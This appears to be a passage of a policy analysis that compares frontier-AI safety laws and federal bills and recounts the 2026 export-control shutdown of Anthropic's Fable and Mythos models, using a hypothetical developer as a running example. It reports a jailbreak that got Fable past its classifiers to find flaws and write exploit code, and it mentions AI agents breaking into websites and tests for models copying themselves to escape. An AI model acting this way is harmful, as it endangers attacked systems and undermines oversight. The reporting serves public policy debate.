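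Critics suspect that money mattered more. The American Prospect reported that industry interests that favoured the new language had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. The week news of her proposal broke, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the group had "scared" the governor. Her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, and Bores had also held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. None of this proves a motive, but Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul's opening offer went further than the state's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked, which the wish for uniform rules does not easily explain.

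The rewrite also changed the test for which companies the law covers, from how much they had spent on computing power to their revenue. A start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors and sold almost nothing could train a model as capable as Tamarack without being subject to the main duties. The amendment also dropped a clause on distilled models, which the drafters had included partly to cover companies such as DeepSeek.

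Bores still called the result a victory, saying it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

### Illinois brings back the outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's definition of catastrophic risk is almost identical to those in California's and New York's laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must file ownership statements from January 2027, and must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor from January 2028.

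The audit rules are meant to keep the auditor independent. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that hides an incident.

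These rules would make it much harder for Northmoor to claim it had run tests when it hadn't, but they would do less about a weak plan. The auditor has to report whether the company has substantially complied with the act, which mostly means whether it has written the required documents and followed them. If Northmoor's framework allowed the release of models that can attack hospitals, an honest auditor could still confirm that Northmoor had followed it. The auditor could recommend improvements to the company's compliance procedures but could not stop the release.

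### Weak promises and the case for disclosure

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made this criticism in a November 2025 paper opposing SB 53 as a model for federal law. The group argued that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from announcing, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company can drop a promise by publishing a new policy without it. If a company discovers that a model already on sale poses a catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not itself require the company to reduce that risk.

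The group is right about the text, and the timing rules may make the problem worse. A developer has 30 days to publish a major change to its framework, along with a justification. Read literally, this would let Northmoor drop its rule against hospital-hacking models one day, release Tamarack the next and explain the change four weeks later. Readers of the release-day summary might notice the change, but they could do little about it.

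A company that makes strong promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes weak ones, because the state can fine it for breaking them. A careful company's lawyers therefore have a reason to weaken its framework. Public criticism and the fear of looking worse than a rival give the company reasons to keep its promises strong, and it is hard to say in general which pressure is greater.

The main argument for disclosure is that the technology changes fast, as John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A disclosure law lets lawmakers act now and keep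 learning. Companies can improve their tests without a change in the law, and officials can see which precautions several companies have adopted before making any compulsory.

This argument is persuasive when nobody yet knows which tests or safeguards work. A legislature that had written a detailed list of required tests in 2024 would probably have had to replace most of it by now. But the argument does not apply to a company whose own tests have already shown that its model is dangerous. In that case, more disclosure would not protect a hospital from Tamarack. A state could let companies design their own tests and still forbid them to release a model that fails. New York's original bill was close to that design, though it judged the model by the risk it posed and not by the company's own test.

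Disclosures are also good evidence only if somebody checks them. The California experts wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient", and cited the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding. SB 53 still lost its audit requirement. California can investigate a suspicious claim, but it has no routine way to identify one, so it depends on whistleblowers, journalists and rival companies. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

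### The first year of SB 53

The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was confident it had complied. Under SB 53, the watchdog could take the alleged violation to the Attorney General, whereas it could only have publicised a complaint if the commitments had been voluntary. That month, the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said his office was building up its own AI expertise (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). No fine under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December.

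Later in the year, the narrow definition of an incident became a practical problem. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He mentioned laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). California could still investigate, but it was relying on older laws for the kind of event that had led many people to want SB 53.

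Singer and colleagues found that risks which had been hypothetical when SB 53 passed were now "serious, documented concerns". Models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. Singer and colleagues still regard the law as a critical first step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Their call for fuller incident reports is more telling because they are sympathetic to the law. Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead the 2025 report behind it and has since joined Anthropic.

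The public cannot yet see how many incidents companies have reported. The reports are confidential, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027.

Newsom has begun to reconsider some of what California gave up. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The recommendations were due on 16 November, but the state had not published them by 17 November, when Moses wrote. California has also passed SB 813, which creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405, which will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

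## The first federal bills to require a test or licence before release

Senators were discussing licences for AI models before California's legislature took up SB 1047. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for powerful models. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing.

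When Senator John Kennedy pressed for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any work above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass set tests before release, such as a check that they could not copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and outside experts would audit the results. Altman thought computing power was the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but he preferred a list of capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He wanted licences only for systems much more powerful than the models of 2023, and said such systems might take a long time to arrive.

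Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a review like the one for new drugs and an agency that could recall products later. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for risky uses of AI, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047. She conceded, though, that some tools might need a licence. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would "run circles" around any new agency that lacked money and scientists.

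That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a short outline, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by AI could sue.

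Altman wanted tests that a model had to pass, but the framework was looser on this point and required only that a company have a testing programme. Unless the oversight body added stricter rules, Northmoor could apparently have kept its licence after Tamarack did badly in its tests.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He and Hawley took two years to introduce a bill on testing frontier models, and it did not require a licence.

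### The 2024 bill: a 90-day review and a power to prohibit

A bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Republican, moved faster. It published its own framework in April 2024 and introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on 19 December. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Policy, which supported the bill, called it the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI.

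The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 calculations in training, were accessible to people in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear science or cyber operations. The threshold applied to specialised models too, so the bill left open the gap Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. A biology model trained with fewer calculations would have escaped both bills.

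The bill dealt with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and barred officials from requiring tests for anything else. It did not cover a model that might escape its developer's control unless the model also posed one of those five risks. The bill set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Officials would estimate how easily a person could create such a threat without any covered model, then measure how much easier a new model made it. A company therefore could not defend a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival already sold an equally dangerous one.

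A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have run the reviews. The bill authorised $50 million for it, more than three times CAISI's present budget. For Tamarack, the process would have gone like this:

1. Northmoor runs an evaluation designed by the office, then sends in the results with written notice that it wants to release the model.
2. The office decides whether to open a review. If it does, it has 90 days to judge Northmoor's safeguards against a standard rubric, and it can demand more material.
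3. The head of the office may prohibit the release if the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, and must explain the decision.
4. Northmoor can ask for a fresh review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each may take another 90 days.

Senator Maggie Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called the evaluation a "take-home test" and compared the review to the work of CFIUS, the federal committee that checks foreign investments in American companies for security risks. It also promised a "presumption of approval", a phrase that does not appear in the bill. The bill's design had roughly that effect, because a developer could release its model unless the reviewing office prohibited it, which gave officials a veto, a slightly weaker power than licensing.

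The drafting may have weakened the veto further. The bill required Northmoor to submit its results before releasing the model, but it did not expressly require Northmoor to wait for the 90 days to pass, and it left timelines to later regulations. Without a regulation requiring the wait, Northmoor could have submitted the results on Monday and published Tamarack's weights on Tuesday, and a prohibition in March would have achieved very little.

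The penalties were harsher than California's. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to 10 years in prison. Any other violation of the act, such as skipping the evaluation, could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. A year at that rate would have cost Northmoor $365 million, nearly half its revenue.

The bill would also have regulated the computing industry. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud services would have had to check the identity of foreign customers. Owners of the largest data centers would have had to report the centers' locations. This rule would have applied to centers that could, in theory, carry out 10^26 calculations in about 12 days.

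Romney called the bill a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. AIP's tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists the introduction as the only action on the bill.

### The 2025 bill: compulsory testing

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would require the Energy Department to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have to take part, whatever its revenue. So would anyone who substantially modified such a model for commercial use. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of which models are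 covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* noted that the Energy Department has some of the world's most capable supercomputers and long experience of national security research, but predicted that civil-liberties advocates and industry would question why an energy agency should oversee AI.

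If the department asked, Northmoor would have to hand over Tamarack's code, training data and weights, and details of how the model was designed and trained. The state laws require far less. Illinois, for example, lets a company keep sensitive documents on its own premises during an audit.

The department would have teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies attack the model, and would bring in independent assessors where feasible. The aim would be to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a much wider category than catastrophic risk. It includes threats to critical infrastructure, use of the model as a weapon by foreign adversaries, deception by the model, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market. "Loss of control" covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that exceeded a requested length would qualify. Such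 loose wording would be a poor basis for a ban, though it does little harm in a research programme.

The programme would also have to produce a plan for permanent federal oversight. The first version would be due in Congress within 360 days, which might leave only about nine months of testing to base it on. The plan would have to analyse the test results, recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and address ways to monitor computing hardware and whether a new agency was needed. The department would update it every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

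A separate clause requires the programme to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill defines artificial superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks.

### Whether a model that tested badly could still go on sale

Some press reports described the bill as an approval system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would bar a model's release until the model met safety criteria. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, also described a system of testing and approval.

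The text does not support this, because it forbids release only if the developer is not taking part in the programme or has failed to provide what the department asked for. It sets no pass mark and gives no official the power to reject a model. If the tests showed that Tamarack could shut down hospitals across the country, the department would send Northmoor a report identifying the risk and might recommend ways to contain it. Northmoor could then release the model unchanged without breaking this law.

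In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley's office described the bill as creating a duty to submit information before release. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, read the bill the same way in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) and welcomed it as a first step.

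The bill is less clear about when Northmoor could release Tamarack. It does not define "taking part" or set a deadline for the department to finish a test. If taking part means waiting for the results, a slow department could delay the release for months, even though it has no power to reject the model. If it means only handing over the files, Northmoor could release the model before anyone had tested it.

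An unfavourable report might still restrain a company in other ways. If Northmoor ignored an official warning and an attacker then used Tamarack against a hospital, Northmoor would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. But the hospital's lawyers would need to obtain the report, and the department could classify much of the testing.

The fine for not taking part, or for releasing a model without taking part, is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The 2024 bill had set $1 million a day as the maximum. A year of fines at the minimum rate would be less than 1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year, so Biometric Update's view that the figure would hurt even the largest companies seems doubtful at that rate. Such a company would probably comply anyway, since taking part does not stop it from selling its model.

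MIRI regretted that the bill did not require disclosure before training or before a company used a model internally. The bill does give officials some access that early, because a company counts as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run, and developers must provide materials on request. But companies don't have to announce a run, so officials would need to know about it already to request anything.

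### Delay, trade secrets and large companies

When the 2025 bill appeared, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported that the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. Altman had made a similar point at the 2023 hearing, even while asking for a licensing requirement. Romney's group addressed the fear of delay with the 90-day limit and the presumption of approval. Hawley responded that his bill did little, calling it "pretty modest" in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

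Ninety days is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months. But Altman told the senators that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, so the review could have run alongside that testing. A rejection followed by a second review would have delayed a release much longer.

The 2024 bill required the new office to write procedures for protecting companies' sensitive information, including trade secrets. The 2025 bill requires companies to hand over far more information but includes no such instruction, a surprising omission for a bill concerned with foreign adversaries. Classified testing would keep results from the public and from rivals, but a government copy of Tamarack's weights would give thieves another target.

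At the 2023 hearing, Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. Marcus agreed and warned of "regulatory capture", in which rules are so burdensome that only big companies can comply. The 2024 bill stated as a principle that new requirements should not bar new entrants, but it exempted nobody. In both bills, the real protection for small companies was the compute threshold, which would not help a challenger like Northmoor. Northmoor is counting on one new model, while a larger rival could keep selling its existing products during a three-month review. The 2025 bill would be easier on Northmoor if taking part did not require waiting for the results.

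Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) criticised the 2025 bill as "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. The bill does order the department to recommend licensing requirements, but Congress would have to pass another law to impose them. By contrast, Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford as saying that testing before release is important "but it is not enough", and that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterwards. The bill does not require incident reports.

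Blumenthal's bill also provides no new money, despite his warning about agencies without resources. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start testing the most advanced models in the world.

### The push for a vote in 2026

The Senate referred the 2025 bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and *S. 2938*, a page on the bill tracker LegisLetter, listed no later action as of June 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, after AI agents had broken into public websites and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned of existential risks. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the senators wrote in a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

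Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so support from both parties helps. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. The bill appears not to have received a vote by early December, about a month before it would lapse.

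## The June 2026 order that withdrew two Anthropic models

While the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was still in committee, the executive branch blocked two models. Officials had been alarmed since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. This model could find unknown flaws in software, including open-source code that experts had examined for decades, and combine them into a working attack without human help.

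Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. It first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). It later gave the model to about 40 more American companies.

Foreign governments and businesses also wanted access. US officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic later added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The affair still damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before the public had used any Mythos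 model.

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House had meanwhile spent weeks arguing over how far to regulate. In May it scrapped a draft order that proposed 90 days of compulsory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The much weaker order that Trump signed on 2 June let developers volunteer a model for government tests for up to 30 days before giving it to outside partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The director of the NSA would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered.

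The order also disclaimed any licensing power, but more narrowly than officials later suggested. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that nothing "in this section" authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. A later clause expressly preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and another says that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The Commerce Department could therefore turn to export law ten days later without breaking the order's terms, although the move was hard to reconcile with the order's promise not to stifle the industry.

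### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both used the same underlying model. Fable's extra protection came largely from classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

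Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. With it, they got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every company's frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

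The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

### How an export control reached users at home

Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners' access to the two models. Anthropic would need a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

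Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a Canadian student in Ohio, or to let its own foreign engineers use the models. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Northmoor would have the same problem if it received such a letter about Tamarack, unless it had already verified its customers' nationality.

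The Commerce Department often sends such private letters, which it calls "is-informed" letters. They usually tell a maker of chips or chipmaking equipment that it needs a licence to deal with particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreigner in the world.

The order also broke with the department's own reading of the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that held that using software remotely is not an export if the software stays where it is. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. One regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users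 in countries such as China and Russia, not foreigners in general. However, the law firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had gone through the public notice process that the statute requires for such controls, and whether other models already on sale had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

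### Rival accounts of the reasons

The letter did not explain the danger, so the public had to rely on what each side told reporters. On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later gave other models the same tasks. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the one piece of attack code involved.

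The administration blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. A senior official made a similar complaint in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fox also gave a much more alarming account of the jailbreak, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything, and said that officials had demanded the withdrawal of Fable in their first call but given no details.

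The government may have had another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. That would help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable, and why the government used export law. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

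The public evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic. The company had an interest in the result of its tests, but it named the models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the work. The government published nothing to support its view. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also described the abilities in Amazon's report as ordinary.

The government had a better argument than the one its officials gave reporters. Because Fable and Mythos share a model, Fable's safeguards are all that keep the public from Mythos's hacking abilities. Even a small flaw in them was a reason to look urgently for a bigger one. But that argument is a better case for rapid testing than for a 90-minute deadline.

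### What it took to lift the order

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He cited "significant progress" in the talks. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Fable went back on sale on 1 July after almost three weeks off the market.

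Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also makes Fable refuse more innocent requests from programmers, including requests to fix insecure software. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

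*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could bring the controls back if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

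Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it needs and how easily people could find it. Amazon's technique would apparently score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. In June neither the industry nor the government had an agreed scale, so nobody could say how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials would act.

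### OpenAI's two-week wait

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

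GPT-5.6 had not reached the level that OpenAI's safety framework treats as critical for hacking, according to the company's own tests. OpenAI still agreed to a limited preview from 26 June. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems and others.

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer.

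### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The White House finished its voluntary framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. The June order had classified the hacking tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself. An official said the White House did not have to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, but that much of the industry did not know which models it covered.

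Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applied to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and left out open models. Northmoor could therefore have kept Tamarack outside the framework by publishing its weights. Few companies would give away such an expensive model to avoid a 30-day review. Still, officials had exempted the models they could not withdraw after release, while choosing to review those they could withdraw most easily.

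In September, companies still had basic questions about whom to contact and who would see their models. In Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), one person summed up the official definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, agreeing to a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

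The accord is much quicker than Illinois law, which will not require an outside audit until 2028. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the December deadline for hiring auditors. A company that missed that deadline would break a promise to the president but would not break the law. The accord also does not require companies to get the auditor's permission before releasing a model.

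### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together are the "functional equivalent" of a licensing regime. Sexton agrees that a standing government veto over new models is "already the status quo". The White House rejects this description. When reporters learned that OpenAI had a "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), also claimed that the June order bars compulsory licensing, though the order's text only declines to authorise it.

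The denial is hard to reconcile with what happened to Anthropic. The letter of 12 June explicitly required a licence, and when Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

OpenAI's case is less clear. Nobody ordered it to wait, and Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of similar treatment cannot fully explain why it waited. But after 12 June, any company that considered refusing a request knew how the Commerce Department might respond. The White House's account would be easier to believe if a leading developer had refused such a request and released its model without trouble.

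"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government treated the most capable closed models that summer. Calling it a "system" goes too far, because a licensing system tells companies which models need approval and what they must show to get it. Northmoor, which was not at the August meeting, could legally have released Tamarack without asking anyone, but it would have risked receiving a letter afterward.

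A licence would also have given Anthropic protection that testing with US officials did not. Officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, but, as Sexton points out, Amazon's warning two days after the launch reached officials who had not taken part in those tests.

### Fast action with no clear appeal

The government went from Jassy's call to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day. No legislature could have acted that fast. If the jailbreak had given criminals the full abilities of Mythos, that speed might have prevented serious harm. But acting so quickly depended on Anthropic being able to switch the models off. The later reviews were also fairly quick, and both companies had their models fully back on the market or newly released well within the 90 days that Romney's bill would have allowed. The haste was worst at the start, when Anthropic had almost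 no time to examine the evidence or suggest a smaller fix.

It is harder to judge whether the government treated developers equally. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws and stayed on sale, and Sexton doubts that a similar warning about it would have led to a similar order. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. Sacks denied that the export order was connected to the dispute. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later give his denial some support, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. But OpenAI received only a request and staggered its launch, whereas Anthropic's order was backed by criminal penalties. This may be because Fable was already on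 sale, but nobody outside the government can check without a published standard.

Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a jailbreak or a detailed hacking test could help attackers, but that doesn't explain why the government has to hide its rules for choosing which companies get a model early. The Center for American Progress says an administration could, for example, quietly give its own party's national committee early access before an election and leave out the other party's. The organisation thinks the action against Mythos may well have been legitimate, but it does not want any president to hold this power alone.

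Anthropic also had no one independent within the department to appeal to. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but six days later the House members were still asking what criteria would decide the outcome. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that even when Lutnick restored some access, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". A court could in principle have struck down the order, but a company that is losing customers every day has good reason to negotiate instead. OpenAI had received only a request, so it had even less to challenge.

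Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants any such restriction to be temporary, disclosed and open to court review. Two bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would put emergency powers over AI models into law.

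## The FRONTIER and AI Kill Switch bills: release allowed unless officials step in

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a frontier model without asking permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could order it to stop in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, six weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw Fable and Mythos. The bill would give officials clear authority to take that kind of action and require them to explain their reasons.

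### From a discussion draft to a bill

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the same two members published in early June. Much of the draft dealt with schools, job statistics and research grants. Its safety rules would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, hire a licensed auditor and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Her office wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the aim was to turn the leading state laws into national standards. The draft gave no official the power to stop a dangerous model. A safety group complained that it did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

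The July bill kept the draft's safety rules, dropped most of its other provisions and added the emergency power. It cut the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and extended the main duties to much smaller companies. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI, had been worried about the draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

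The July bill left out two provisions of the draft. One would have given whistleblowers their jobs back with double back pay if a company punished them, and the other would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The July bill would override fewer state laws than the draft, but the override would no longer expire after three years.

### Three tiers of developer

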